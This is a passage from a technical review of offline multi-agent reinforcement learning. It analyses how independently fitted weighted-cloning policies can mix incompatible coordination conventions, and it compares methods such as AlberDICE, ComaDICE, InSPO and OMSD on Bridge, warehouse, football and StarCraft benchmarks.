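| StarCraft II, Protoss, expert (win rate) | 37.5% | 22.5% | 49.4% |

The gains were large on HalfCheetah, but on Ant both OMGMG and ComaDICE scored only slightly above the average return in the data. Results also depended on the settings. Increasing λ raised the estimated values, and setting it too high could make them diverge. Allowing actions too far from the data also led to overestimates. The experiments are good evidence that limited extrapolation can raise average performance, but not that it avoids rare but serious failures.

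Duan and colleagues define "moderate" generalisation by the distance between whole joint actions, which would exclude many harmful mixtures of safe joint actions. For instance, two robots driving towards each other can pass safely if both swerve left or both swerve right. A joint action in which one swerves left and the other right is far from both of these. But the practical algorithm replaces this distance limit with a forward KL penalty and gives each agent an independent policy. The penalty then splits into a separate weighted-cloning term for each agent, so it no longer limits how far the joint action can be from the data.

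The theorem does not cover discrete actions, which Duan and colleagues acknowledge are harder for their approach, despite its good results in StarCraft II. With discrete actions, the smallest possible change to (go, wait) is to switch one robot's command, which leads to either a wasted step or a collision.

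## Measurements in simulated multi-agent tasks

Bridge is a multi-step version of the XOR game. Two agents have to cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions, and only one can cross at a time. Matsunaga and colleagues made the task harder by starting both agents on the bridge. Only two joint first moves are then optimal, (Left, Left) and (Right, Right). In each, one agent advances while the other backs out of the way. If the agents mix the two, they either move into each other or both retreat.

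The researchers trained on two datasets. The optimal dataset holds 500 trajectories from a hand-written policy that randomly picks which agent crosses first. The mixed dataset holds those trajectories plus 500 of uniformly random moves. The table shows average returns with standard errors over five random seeds.

| | Optimal data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Average return in the data | −1.26 | −4.56 |
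| Plain cloning | −2.21 ± 0.90 | −5.88 ± 0.49 |
| OptiDICE with weighted cloning | −2.71 ± 0.69 | −1.76 ± 0.17 |
| ICQ | −1.81 ± 0.12 | −6.01 ± 0.00 |
| OMAR | −6.01 ± 0.00 | −6.01 ± 0.00 |
| MADTKD | −4.31 ± 0.27 | −6.58 ± 0.26 |
| AlberDICE | −1.27 ± 0.03 | −1.29 ± 0.00 |

On the optimal data, both cloning methods scored worse on average than the trajectories they copied, although every trajectory was a perfect crossing. The two methods should perform alike here because the trajectories are all equally good, and their scores differ by less than half a standard error.

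The averages alone are weak evidence, because plain cloning's average is only one standard error (0.90) below AlberDICE's, and its five runs had a standard deviation of about 2. The learned policies are more informative. Matsunaga and colleagues plotted each agent's choices at the starting position after training on the optimal data, and only AlberDICE, which updates the agents in turn, had converged to one of the two optimal pairs. OMAR had converged to (Left, Right), which causes a collision.

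### Why random data may have helped

Weighted cloning scored −2.71 on the optimal data and −1.76 on the mixed data, which adds 500 random trajectories. The apparent improvement of 0.95 is about 1.3 times its standard error, so with five seeds it could easily be chance.

If the improvement is real, it could come from better coverage of states. It can't come from the weights just discarding the random records, since that would leave only the optimal dataset. If both agents retreat on the first move, for example, they reach a position that no optimal trajectory contains, so a policy trained only on optimal data has never learned what to do there. The random trajectories probably include that position, and weighting can pick out the useful moves among them. Matsunaga and colleagues note that the optimal dataset covers few states and that policies may act poorly outside them.

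On this account, weighted cloning still mixes the two conventions at the start but recovers better afterwards. Its remaining gap to AlberDICE on the mixed data is 0.47, nearly three standard errors. A bad joint action also need not be out-of-distribution in the mixed dataset, because the random moves at the start almost certainly include collisions that a fitted team could repeat.

The benefit of weighting itself is much clearer. On the mixed data, plain cloning also copied the random moves and scored 4.12 lower than weighted cloning, a gap of about eight standard errors.

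### Warehouse, football and StarCraft

Matsunaga and colleagues also ran 16 larger tests: six in the simulated warehouse, four in simulated football and six in StarCraft II battles. The selected results below are average scores for the warehouse and success rates for the others.

| Task | Agents | Plain cloning | OptiDICE with weighted cloning | AlberDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 11 × 11 map | 2 | 8.80 | 8.70 | 11.15 |
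| Warehouse, 11 × 11 map | 6 | 14.06 | 14.02 | 15.72 |
| Warehouse, 11 × 20 map | 2 | 5.54 | 4.84 | 5.97 |
| Warehouse, 11 × 20 map | 6 | 8.90 | 8.47 | 9.65 |
| Football, run, pass and shoot | 2 | 69% | 71% | 75% |
| Football, counterattack | 4 | 70% | 67% | 83% |
| Football, corner kick | 10 | 24% | 26% | 36% |
| StarCraft, 8 marines against 9 | 8 | 48% | 47% | 67% |

AlberDICE had a higher average than weighted cloning in all 16 tests. Some gaps are small compared with the uncertainty, such as the one in two-player football, where the standard errors are 7 and 12 points.

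Weighted cloning did no better than plain cloning overall, scoring lower in 10 of the 16 tests and higher in six, usually by very little. One possible reason is the temperature, which the researchers set to α = 1 for OptiDICE in the warehouse and football tasks. At that temperature, a record with an advantage of 0.1 gets only about 11% more weight than an average one. If most advantages in these tasks are small, weighted cloning is close to plain cloning.

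Policies trained on the warehouse and football logs could plausibly fail to coordinate. To produce varied behaviour, Matsunaga and colleagues trained a model that chooses the agents' actions in sequence, each depending on the earlier ones. For the warehouse, they pooled expert trajectories from three separately trained copies of the model. For football, they combined 1,000 expert trajectories with 1,000 from policies that performed about 60% as well.

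The warehouse results only partly fit the pattern expected from coordination failures. Matsunaga and colleagues say that precise coordination matters more on the larger map because it has more narrow passages, and they note that AlberDICE's lead there is largest with six robots. However, its lead over weighted cloning on that map does not grow steadily with the number of robots: it is 1.13 with two, 0.50 with four and 1.18 with six. In percentage terms, the lead is larger on the open map than on the larger map with two and four robots, and slightly smaller with six.

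Besides coordination, AlberDICE also differs from weighted cloning in its last step, which follows learned estimates of how good each action is and penalises departures from the data. Park and colleagues found that a similar approach usually beats weighted cloning even with a single agent, so AlberDICE's lead could come partly from better use of these estimates. The scores do not separate this effect from that of better coordination.

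### Counting out-of-distribution joint actions

To measure the failure more directly, Matsunaga and colleagues built a detector for unfamiliar joint actions. It starts with a neural network whose weights are random and stay fixed. This network turns any state and joint action into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the recorded examples. The novelty score is the squared prediction error:

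U(s,a) = ‖f(s,a) − h(s,a)‖²

where f is the random network and h is the trained one. The error should be small for inputs like those in the data and larger for unfamiliar ones. The researchers called a joint action OOD if its score was above the 99.9% quantile of the scores in the data. By construction, this flags 0.1% of the recorded joint actions.

The detector was applied to the joint actions that each method chose in recorded states from two StarCraft maps. In 8m_vs_9m, eight marines fight nine. In 3s5z_vs_3s6z, three stalkers and five zealots fight three stalkers and six zealots.

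| Method | 8m_vs_9m: flagged OOD | 8m_vs_9m: success | 3s5z_vs_3s6z: flagged OOD | 3s5z_vs_3s6z: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.1% | 48% | 0.3% | 45% |
| OptiDICE with weighted cloning | 0.1% | 47% | 0.3% | 42% |
| MADTKD | 1.7% | 14% | 0.8% | 18% |
| AlberDICE | 4.8% | 67% | 1.6% | 63% |
| OMAR | 16.5% | 45% | 5.7% | 60% |
| ICQ | 54.7% | 12% | 26.2% | 31% |

Weighted cloning tied with plain cloning for the lowest rate of OOD joint actions in the table, although Matsunaga and colleagues argue that it can select such actions. On 8m_vs_9m, its rate matched the data's. AlberDICE, which they designed to avoid OOD joint actions, chose them 48 times as often as weighted cloning on that map and about five times as often on the other. They emphasise that AlberDICE chose far fewer OOD joint actions than ICQ and OMAR did, and won more often.

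The OOD rate is also a poor predictor of success. MADTKD had a lower rate than AlberDICE on both maps but won far less often. On the second map, OMAR had 19 times the OOD rate of weighted cloning but won 60% of battles, compared with 42% for weighted cloning.

### Explaining the clash with the theory

The mathematical argument applies when the target policy π∗ coordinates the agents' actions and the log lacks the mixed combinations. StarCraft data may not meet these conditions. Bui and colleagues used the same public StarCraft data and report that it came from agents trained with MAPPO, an online learning method in which each agent has its own policy and acts without knowing what the others will do. Jin and Montana call such independent or partly independent data collection "a common scenario".

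If the agents in the log chose independently in a given state, any combination of actions that they each sometimes took had some chance of occurring. Weighted cloning only teaches each agent actions from its own records for that state. Whatever the weights, the fitted team can therefore only choose joint actions that the behaviour policy could have produced, although a finite log may not contain all of them.

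The team can still act badly without choosing OOD joint actions. Suppose two independent players of the XOR game generate a dataset in which all four joint actions are equally common. Sharp weights favour AB and BA, but the fitted players still choose AA or BB half the time. An accurate detector would flag neither, because both are in the dataset. The theory therefore implies an OOD rate near zero for this kind of data, and such a rate doesn't show that the agents are coordinating.

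The explanation is incomplete, because pooling data from several independent teams can make the agents' actions dependent in the combined log, as with the day and night shifts in the warehouse. Neither study reports how many separately trained teams produced the battles on these two maps. If only one did, AlberDICE's lead of about 20 percentage points on each map can't come from avoiding joint actions that the behaviour policy would never produce.

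Exact ties may also be rare. Two marines could both attack the enemy on the left or both attack the one on the right, but small differences in distance and health will often make one target better. If the detector were perfect, the 0.1% rate on 8m_vs_9m would mean that very few states were ties. Two agents facing an even choice mix the conventions half the time, so if just one state in a hundred were a tie, the rate would rise by 0.5 percentage points. Near-ties would add less, but the temperature would have to be low for the weights to favour the slightly better option, and weighted cloning's similarity to plain cloning suggests that the weights had little effect.

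It is less clear whether the detector would notice a mixed joint action. Suppose the random network's output were a sum of one term per agent. After training on AA, AB and BA, a second network of the same form would predict the output for BB exactly, for the same reason that value decomposition assigns BB a definite value. The novelty score for BB would be zero even though the log never contained it. Real networks are not exactly additive, but they may be close enough to give new combinations of familiar actions low novelty scores.

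Novelty scores can vary between states as well as between actions, and the most unusual 0.1% of all records set the threshold. An unusual combination of actions in a common state might score lower than an ordinary combination in a rare state.

ICQ's rate of 54.7% shows that the detector can flag joint actions. But ICQ's value estimates often became unstable in StarCraft, so its agents may have chosen individually unusual actions. Matsunaga and colleagues don't report a direct check, which would take recorded joint actions, replace one agent's action with one that agent took in a similar state, and measure how often the detector flags the result.

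The low rate could also come from imitating mediocre data. A perfect copy of the behaviour policy would be flagged about 0.1% of the time and would win as often as the recorded teams. Weighted cloning matched plain cloning to within three percentage points on all six StarCraft maps, which fits this explanation well. AlberDICE departed from the data more often and won more often, so some of its unfamiliar joint actions may have been improvements.

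However, imitation alone is a sufficient explanation only if the agents' actions in the log were weakly coordinated or the detector missed mixed conventions. If the actions were strongly coordinated, independently cloned policies would mix the log's conventions, and a good detector would flag the mixtures.

The most likely explanation is that the data were collected independently and the weights were too mild to matter, but the experiment cannot rule out that the detector missed out-of-distribution joint actions. It would have been better to measure this in Bridge or the warehouse task. The Bridge log has two known modes, and its optimal first moves are few enough to count without a detector.

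(The choice of how to run the policies can also hide the failure. If a log contains (go, wait) 51% of the time and (wait, go) 49%, and each robot takes its most probable action, they coordinate perfectly. That probably does not explain the low rate here, because Matsunaga and colleagues describe the tested actions as samples from the policies.)

### A weighted-cloning method that wins benchmarks

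ComaDICE's results are similarly puzzling. It also fits each agent's policy separately by weighted cloning, yet Bui and colleagues found that it beat most of their baselines on SMACv2, a harder set of StarCraft battles with random starting positions and unit types, and on simulated robots in which different agents control different joints.

The SMACv2 data came from running MAPPO for 10 million training steps and collecting 1,000 trajectories for each of 15 tasks. ComaDICE had the highest win rate on 13 tasks and tied for the highest on another. Its average win rate was 27.0%, compared with 22.1% for plain cloning and 20.5% for OMIGA. Among the six baselines, plain cloning had the best or equal-best result on 12 of the 15 tasks. It would have been unlikely to match or beat five more elaborate methods so often if copying each agent separately had badly damaged coordination.

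ComaDICE's weights are also fairly mild. With the divergence Bui and colleagues chose, a record's weight is 1 + A/α if its advantage A is positive and exp(A/α) if it is negative. They set α to 10, which gave the best results among values from 0.01 to 100. A record with an advantage of 5 gets a weight of 1.5, and one with an advantage of −5 gets 0.61. These weights push the policy towards better behaviour without moving it very far from the log.

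The comparison with the data itself is less flattering. The table shows average returns, with win rates in brackets.

| SMACv2 task | Data | Plain cloning | ComaDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 15.7 | 12.0 (36.2%) | 14.6 (50.6%) |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 15.2 | 10.8 (30.0%) | 10.7 (30.6%) |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 10.4 | 10.5 (26.9%) | 10.7 (31.2%) |
| Zerg, 20 against 20 | 12.3 | 9.3 (8.1%) | 9.4 (9.4%) |
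| Average of all 15 tasks | 13.7 | 10.5 (22.1%) | 11.7 (27.0%) |

ComaDICE and plain cloning each earned less than the average return in the data on 14 of the 15 tasks. An exact copy of the behaviour policy would match that average, so some return is lost when separate networks learn to imitate these teams. Mixed conventions are one possible cause, particularly if the trajectories came from different stages of MAPPO's training. But the datasets are also small, at 27,500 to 76,700 samples, and small mistakes can compound over a battle, and the returns do not show which cause matters most.

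An older StarCraft task, five marines against six, is a more extreme example. The average return in its "good" dataset is 20.0 with a standard deviation of 0.0, but plain cloning earned 7.0 and ComaDICE 8.7. The lack of variation suggests that someone kept only the battles with a full score, in which case the policies that produced the data may have won much less often than the dataset implies. Selecting battles by outcome can also make the agents' recorded actions depend on one another, even if each agent acted independently, because success depends on their combined actions.

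For the simulated robots, the data came from HAPPO, another live-learning method that gives each agent a separate policy. ComaDICE had the highest average return on 10 of 12 datasets, and OMIGA won on the other two. The expert datasets show how much the effect of separate imitation varies between tasks:

| Robot, expert data | Agents | Return in data | Plain cloning | ComaDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
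| Hopper | 3 | 2,452 | 210 | 2,828 |
| Ant | 2 | 2,055 | 2,046 | 2,057 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 2,785 | 3,251 | 4,083 |

On Ant, plain cloning lost less than 1% of the return, so fitting the two agents separately did almost no harm. On Hopper it lost over 90%. The Hopper data vary widely in quality, with a standard deviation of 1,098, and ComaDICE's weights may have picked out one good way of hopping from several incompatible ones. That would fit the theory, because weighting can remove a worse mode. Hopper also falls over easily, so ordinary imitation errors could have caused the same loss.

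Bui and colleagues' results conflict with Matsunaga and colleagues' on whether AlberDICE outperforms imitation. When Bui and colleagues ran AlberDICE on SMACv2, it won only 8.6% of battles on average, well below plain behaviour cloning. A direct multi-agent version of OptiDICE won 7.6%. They kept the baselines at their default settings, so poor tuning may partly explain the low win rates. Even so, AlberDICE's advantage over imitation is less certain than Matsunaga and colleagues' benchmark results suggest.

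### A larger comparison of ways to extract a policy

Lee and colleagues compared two extraction methods, weighted cloning and BRAC, on a larger scale. They combined each with four ways of structuring the value function and three ways of learning it, one of which had two settings. They ran every combination on four simulated tasks with continuous actions, using four datasets per task, four temperatures and eight random seeds, for a total of 16,384 runs.

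The structure of the value function and the policy extraction method mattered much more than the method used to learn the values. Weighted cloning was more stable than BRAC across the combinations, although BRAC sometimes did well on expert data. Lee and colleagues consider out-of-distribution joint actions the likely cause of BRAC's failures, but they do not report how often either method chose such actions. Their main comparison uses the best return each combination reached, so it reflects what a well-chosen configuration can achieve more than how typical runs perform.

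The version of weighted cloning tested here takes each agent's weights from that agent's own value estimates, unlike OptiDICE and ComaDICE, which weight the joint action. In the XOR game, such weights make the unseen joint action BB much more likely. If the benchmark tasks rewarded similar coordination, weighted cloning should have performed much worse.

The simulated tasks probably don't test whether independent policies mix two good conventions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that standard benchmarks, with frequent rewards shared by the team, involve "relatively weak non-linear coupling among agents". They also include a small game that requires coordination. One agent first chooses between a safe state, where every joint action earns 7, and a risky one, where the joint actions earn 0, 1, 1 and 8. A method that adds up the agents' separate values underestimates the risky state, so the agent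 chooses the safe one. A method that combines the values more flexibly finds the reward of 8. The game has only one best joint action, so it tests how well each method represents values but not whether policies mix conventions.

The study supports weighted cloning as a sensible default for tasks like these. It also shows why a method can have a serious weakness without losing on standard benchmarks, because few of them seem to include the situation that triggers it.

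### No documented case in a deployed system

All the multi-agent measurements in these studies come from simulators, so none of the studies documents the failure in a deployed system. Datres and colleagues tested a physical surgical robot, but it was a single agent.

The absence of reports is weak evidence that the problem is rare in practice. Two warehouse robots might block each other because of faulty sensors, a delayed radio message or badly fitted policies, and an operator could not tell which from a collision report alone. To identify this failure, the operator would need to record the robots' simultaneous actions and the probabilities their policies assigned to those actions. The failure would appear as a series of accidents in which each robot took an action that was common in its training log, but the log did not contain that combination of actions.

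## Trials of remedies: choosing one mode or coordinating the choice

To avoid collisions, the robots at the crossing could settle on one order during training, such as robot 1 always going first, and then act independently. They could instead keep both orders and agree on one each time they meet. If both orders are equally good, settling on one loses no reward and needs no communication. Keeping both requires the robots to share at least one bit of information each time they choose between the two with equal probability.

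### Improving one agent at a time

AlberDICE keeps the policies independent and improves them one agent at a time, holding the others fixed. In the version that Matsunaga and colleagues analyse, the agent whose turn it is solves

maximise over πᵢ: E[r(s,a)] − α · KL(d ‖ d^D)

where d is the frequency with which the updated team visits each pair of state and joint action, d^D is the frequency of that pair in the data, and E[r(s,a)] is the average reward under d. The divergence compares whole joint actions, so it is infinite if the team ever takes one that the log lacks.

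In the XOR game with the log {AA, AB, BA}, if player 2 starts by sometimes picking each action, player 1 must always pick A, because picking B would sometimes produce BB, which is not in the log. Player 2 then chooses between AA, which earns 0, and AB, which earns 1. At α = 0.2, player 2 picks B with probability 0.993. Player 1 still can't pick B without risking BB, so the team stays at AB.

In larger tasks, the algorithm has to estimate all this from the log:

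1. It trains a model of the other agents' recorded actions, given agent i's action. The model predicts these actions one after another, so its input grows only linearly with the number of agents.
2. It resamples the log in proportion to a ratio, ρ, which is the probability that the teammates' current policies give to their recorded actions, divided by the probability of those actions in the data.
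3. From the resampled records, it learns a value for each state and an advantage, eᵢ(s,aᵢ), for each of agent i's actions.
4. It adjusts agent i's policy to raise this advantage, with a penalty for departing from the agent's own recorded behaviour. This minimises the reverse divergence to the target, which favours committing to one mode.

In practice, each agent takes a single small step before the next agent's turn.

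The resampling coordinates the agents. If robot 2 now always waits at the crossing, the resampling removes the records in which it went. Robot 1 went in nearly all the remaining records, so it learns to go.

AlberDICE's objective places an infinite penalty on unseen joint actions, but the practical method never applies it because the resampled records it trains on contain no such actions. This may be why AlberDICE still chose some joint actions that the paper's own detector flagged as out-of-distribution.

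For problems small enough to store a separate policy for every state, Matsunaga and colleagues prove that the updates converge to a Nash policy, in which no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. The agents share one objective, which includes the penalty. No update can lower this objective, and it has an upper limit, so the updates eventually stop improving it.

However, a Nash policy isn't always coordinated. Suppose the log contains all four XOR joint actions equally often and each player picks A half the time. Neither player can gain by changing alone. If player 2 picks A slightly more often, with probability ½ + δ, player 1's best response is to pick B with probability of about ½ + δ/(2α). The imbalance therefore grows only if α is below ½. At higher temperatures, the players return to the even split and fail to coordinate half the time.

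### Weighted cloning that takes teammates into account

InSPO (in-sample sequential policy optimisation), the method that Liu and colleagues propose, shows that weighted cloning itself can settle on one mode. Leaving out one term for now, each agent in turn solves

maximise over πᵢ: Σ exp(Aᵢ(s,aᵢ)/α) · log πᵢ(aᵢ|s), summed over resampled records

This loss is the same as before, except that both the resampling and the advantage Aᵢ reflect what the teammates do after their latest updates.

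The log {AA, AB, BA} again shows the effect. Both players start from plain cloning, so each picks A with probability ⅔. To update player 1, InSPO resamples the records to match player 2's policy, which gives AA half the weight and AB and BA a quarter each. With these weights, player 1 earns an average of ⅓ with A and 1 with B. At α = 0.2, the update therefore raises player 1's probability of picking B to 0.90.

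Player 2 updates after player 1, learning from records that match player 1's new policy. BA makes up 86% of these records, while AB, the only record in which player 2 picks B, makes up 5%, so player 2 picks A with probability 0.93. If both players had made the same update at the same moment, the team would have played BB 82% of the time. With player 2 updating second, the team plays BA 98% of the time and BB 0.7% of the time after a few more rounds. Ordinary weighted cloning gives BB a probability of 25% at this temperature.

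Liu and colleagues' experiments support this. When they made the agents update simultaneously, InSPO failed on this log and chose out-of-distribution joint actions. On Bridge, the full method scored −1.26 with the optimal data and −1.27 with the mixed data, nearly matching the perfect crossings in the log. The two value-decomposition methods they tested there scored below −9.

InSPO's lead nearly disappeared in StarCraft II. Across 16 datasets, it won 55% of battles on average, compared with 54% for the pessimistic method CFCQL and 38% for plain cloning. This fits Liu and colleagues' view that these battles seldom require a choice between incompatible conventions.

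Updating agents in turn also takes longer. On a map with six agents, training took 2.25 hours, three times as long as CFCQL. Liu and colleagues suggest updating blocks of agents together to save time, but agents in the same block could then make conflicting changes.

In large teams, the ratio ρ can become extremely large or small because it multiplies one factor per teammate. InSPO replaces the product with the factors' geometric mean, which is more stable but distinguishes less sharply between records. Suppose that in one record, one of nine teammates took an action it now takes only 1% as often as in the data, and the other eight factors are 1. The full product reduces the record's weight to 1%, but the geometric mean leaves it at 60%. The agent then keeps learning from many situations that its teammates no longer create.

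InSPO's theory also assumes that the recorded agents acted independently. Under this assumption, the penalty for leaving the data splits into one penalty per agent, which does not prevent BB if each player sometimes picked B. In the XOR game, the resampling prevents BB instead.

Liu and colleagues criticise AlberDICE for relying on unrecorded actions when it extracts a policy. That step does use the advantage of every action available to the agent, including actions not recorded in that state. But those advantages never enter a target for learning values, so their errors can't build up through bootstrapping. InSPO, by contrast, fits policies only to recorded actions, but its practical Q-function learns from targets that use actions drawn from the current policy, which may be unrecorded. Both methods add a small penalty on the values of such actions, so neither is purely in-sample.

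### When taking turns leads to a poor outcome

Liu and colleagues also object that AlberDICE can settle on a poor Nash policy. They test this in a game where two players each pick A, B or C. They receive 5 for AA, 10 for BB, 20 for CC and −20 for any mismatch. All three matching pairs are equilibria, since a player who changes alone causes a mismatch.

In the unbalanced log, each player independently picked A 80% of the time, and B and C 10% each. AA therefore makes up 64% of the records, while BB and CC make up 1% each. If a partner picks A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, a player can expect to earn

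25a − 20 from A, 30b − 20 from B, 40c − 20 from C

With the recorded frequencies, these are 0, −17 and −16. A is the best reply, which makes A an even better choice for the partner. C is a better reply than A only if the partner picks C more than ⅝ as often as A.

AlberDICE, OMAR, CFCQL and OMIGA all ended at AA and earned 5, while InSPO found CC and earned 20. When the players in the log had picked all three actions equally often, all five methods found CC.

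So the criticism is correct, and Matsunaga and colleagues acknowledge it. They add that players usually reach good equilibria from a wider range of starting points. That is true in this game, but with the unbalanced log, the players start well within the range that leads to AA.

InSPO escapes by adding a bonus, with weight β, for keeping policies random. Each agent's target policy then becomes proportional to

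μᵢ(aᵢ|s)^(α/(α+β)) · exp(Qᵢ(s,aᵢ)/(α+β))

A large β flattens the recorded frequencies and makes the agent less sensitive to differences in value, so the players keep trying C often enough to discover that it's good when both pick it. β gradually shrinks during training so that they can commit.

With α = 1 and β = 10, exact calculation shows that C becomes the better reply after six alternating updates. With β = 5, the players settle on A. The bonus must therefore be large enough for the particular rewards, and Liu and colleagues tuned its starting value. When they removed the bonus, InSPO also ended at AA.

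That result contradicts one step in the proof that InSPO improves the policy. According to that step, a round of updates finds the best joint policy for the objective, but improving one agent at a time can stop at AA. The improvement guarantee still holds, because it depends only on the weaker fact that no update lowers the objective.

Ordinary weighted cloning does well in this game if its weights come from the joint action's reward. At α = 1, a CC record gets about 3.3 million times the weight of an AA record, which easily makes up for CC records being rare. The results at different temperatures are as follows.

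| Temperature α | Target probability of CC | Mismatches by the fitted team | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 20.0 |
| 2 | 96% | 8% | 16.9 |
| 3 | 68% | 45% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 23% | 40% | −4.3 |
| Very large (plain cloning) | 1% | 34% | −3.3 |

Liu and colleagues measured −3.5 for plain cloning, close to the calculated −3.3.

Joint weights succeed here because they depend on how good CC is, even when a player's partner rarely picked C. The same property makes them fail at the crossing, where both orders are equally good. Alternating updates make the players settle on one order there, but can also keep them in a poor habit.

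One could combine the two by fitting the policies with joint weights and then updating the agents in turn. In the three-equilibrium game, the players would already start at CC. In the XOR game, they would start near the even split, and alternating updates at a low temperature could then move them to AB or BA. But in a task with many steps, the weights would have to come from a learned joint Q-function. In the unbalanced log, the weights would also concentrate on 1% of the records, so errors in a few of those could lead the whole team to the wrong actions.

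### Following one mode with diffusion models

OMSD, the method that Qiao and colleagues propose, applies a similar idea to continuous actions. It describes the recorded behaviour as a chain:

μ(a|s) = μ₁(a₁|s) · μ₂(a₂|s,a₁) · … · μₙ(aₙ|s,a₁,…,aₙ₋₁)

This equation holds for any joint distribution, so it loses no information about coordination. Training has three stages:

1. OMSD learns a joint Q-function by implicit Q-learning, using only recorded actions.
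2. For each agent, it trains a diffusion model of the recorded actions, given the state and the earlier agents' actions. This model provides a score, which is the direction in which a small change to the agent's action would raise its log-probability fastest.
3. The agents then update simple deterministic policies in order. Each one moves its action in a direction that combines the slope of the Q-function with the score, given what the earlier agents' policies now do.

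In the example of two robots that must swerve to the same side, robot 1's recorded actions have a peak on each side, and its score pulls it towards one of them, say the left. Given that robot 1 swerves left, robot 2's recorded actions have a single peak, also on the left. A model of robot 2's actions that was not conditioned on robot 1's action would have two peaks and could pull robot 2 to the right.

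OMSD simplifies the calculation by ignoring how an agent's action affects the probability of later agents' recorded actions. Robot 2 therefore adapts to robot 1's choice, while robot 1 accounts for robot 2 only through the Q-function. When the modes are equally good, it doesn't matter which one robot 1 picks. But if robot 1's action is rare in the log, the later agents' models have little data for that case.

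Qiao and colleagues first tested OMSD in a one-step game with reward a₁ × a₂, where both players should choose 1 or both should choose −1. They drew a million joint actions from two clusters, centred on (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8). OMSD earned 1 in every run, as did a method that learned a single joint policy. Two versions that kept each agent near its own recorded behaviour earned 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.

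We would expect that result if the players ended on the same side in half the runs, earning 1, and on opposite sides in the other half, earning −1. Each player had committed to a single mode, but the two players' modes didn't always match. One of these versions even used a joint Q-function.

The larger tests are harder to interpret. With two agents controlling a simulated running robot, OMSD beat the best earlier method by 0.5 points on expert data and by 19 on mixed data. We would expect a larger lead on mixed data if it contained more conflicting conventions. But OMSD trailed by 24 points on random data. With a simulated ant, it led on expert data and trailed on mixed data, the reverse of what we would expect.

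On expert data for Hopper, OMSD scored 3,595, more than four times as much as OMIGA, the best baseline in Qiao and colleagues' comparison. But ComaDICE had already scored 2,828 on those data with separately fitted policies, so most of OMSD's lead over OMIGA doesn't require a new way of coordinating agents.

Another experiment replaced the diffusion models with simpler models of the recorded actions but kept the chain. These are normalised scores on Predator Prey, a game in which three agents chase a fourth:

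| Data | Implicit Q-learning alone | Chain with a mixture of 8 Gaussians | Chain with a normalising flow | Chain with diffusion (OMSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100.2 | 60.9 | 49.4 | 161.4 |
| Medium quality | 65.4 | 55.3 | 53.2 | 137.1 |
| Random | 53.6 | 86.4 | 114.8 | 133.9 |

On expert and medium-quality data, the chain with a simpler model did worse than implicit Q-learning alone. Modelling the recorded actions accurately therefore matters at least as much as the order in which the agents learn. Agents acting randomly and independently have no shared convention to preserve, so preserving one cannot explain the gain on random data, which probably comes largely from the joint Q-function.

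Qiao and colleagues' plots suggest that the learned policies mostly stay near the recorded joint actions, but the plots do not show how often the policies choose out-of-distribution joint actions. The researchers have not tested OMSD with discrete actions, where it would need a replacement for the score, or with more than six agents.

### Does AlberDICE assume independent data?

Qiao and colleagues argue that AlberDICE also treats the agents' recorded actions as independent. They point to its use of the product

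d^D(s,aᵢ) · π^D(a₋ᵢ|s,aᵢ)

where π^D(a₋ᵢ|s,aᵢ) is the recorded probability of the other agents' actions. But this probability depends on aᵢ, so the product is exact for any joint distribution. It would assume independence only if aᵢ were missing from the second factor. At the crossing, AlberDICE's data model can represent the fact that robot 2 always waited when robot 1 went.

The derivation doesn't assume independence at the extraction step either, even though the penalty there compares each agent only with its own recorded behaviour. The advantage eᵢ already includes a term for how probable the teammates' actions are, given agent i's action, and adding this term to the penalty gives the divergence for the whole joint action. In practice, errors in the learned advantage could still weaken the constraint.

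### Letting agents see earlier choices

An autoregressive policy keeps several modes by letting each agent see what the earlier agents have chosen. It has the same chain structure as OMSD's model of the data, but the agents also use this structure when they act. Robot 1 chooses to go or wait with equal probability, and robot 2 sees the choice and does the opposite. The only change to weighted cloning is that each agent's network also takes the earlier agents' recorded actions as inputs. With enough data and a flexible network, the fitted policy can match π∗ exactly, without mixing the modes.

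Coordinating the choice requires communication at run time. Each robot has to wait for the previous robots' choices, or one computer has to make all the choices and send them out. If the robots choose in turn and each takes 20 milliseconds to choose and send an action, the tenth robot receives the information it needs 180 milliseconds after the first one starts. That delay may be acceptable for a warehouse robot approaching a crossing, but it would be too long for many motor controllers. If a message is lost, the next robot also has to act without the information it needs.

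*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests three autoregressive models on logs of simulated tasks, including the Robot Warehouse. All three models use a network design called Sable. One learns by plain behaviour cloning, another uses a pessimistic Q-learning loss, and the third, Oryx, uses an autoregressive version of ICQ. The version of ICQ that relied on value decomposition chose BB in the penalty XOR game.

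The study mainly tests whether training on several tasks helps with unfamiliar ones, so "out-of-distribution" in its title refers to tasks, not joint actions. Averaged over the three models, training on many tasks instead of one raised performance on unseen warehouse tasks 5.4-fold. Across all four environments, the average gain was 3.2-fold. Adding records from the same warehouse tasks improved performance on those tasks but did little for new ones.

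These results show that autoregressive policies can learn from logs with varying numbers of agents. They don't show how much the agents benefit from seeing one another's choices, because agents can see them in all three models. To measure this, one could train the same network with and without the earlier agents' actions as inputs, then count mixed joint actions.

Liu and colleagues point out that autoregressive methods that also learn values may need data the log doesn't contain, because their value functions depend on earlier agents' actions. If robot 1's policy moves towards an action that was rare in the log, there may be no data on how robot 2 should respond. Weighted cloning avoids evaluating such responses in training, but robot 2 may still have to respond to the rare action when the policy runs.

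### A shared signal or a fixed convention

Agents can also coordinate without seeing one another's choices if they all receive the same random signal, z. The joint policy is then

π(a₁,a₂|s) = Σ_z p(z) · π₁(a₁|s,z) · π₂(a₂|s,z)

At the crossing, z could be a coin toss. On heads, robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits, and on tails they do the reverse. Given z, the robots act independently, but together they reproduce both modes without colliding. With K equally common modes, z needs log₂ K bits.

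The robots don't have to send this signal at each crossing. An operator could give them the same list of random numbers before the shift, and they could use the next number at each step. They must agree on which step they're at. If one robot is a step behind, the two read unrelated numbers and fail to coordinate half the time, just as they would without a signal.

Agents also need distinct roles when one should go and the other should wait, because two identical agents with the same observation, signal and deterministic policy will either both go or both wait. A shared signal is enough by itself when the agents should do the same thing, such as both swerving left.

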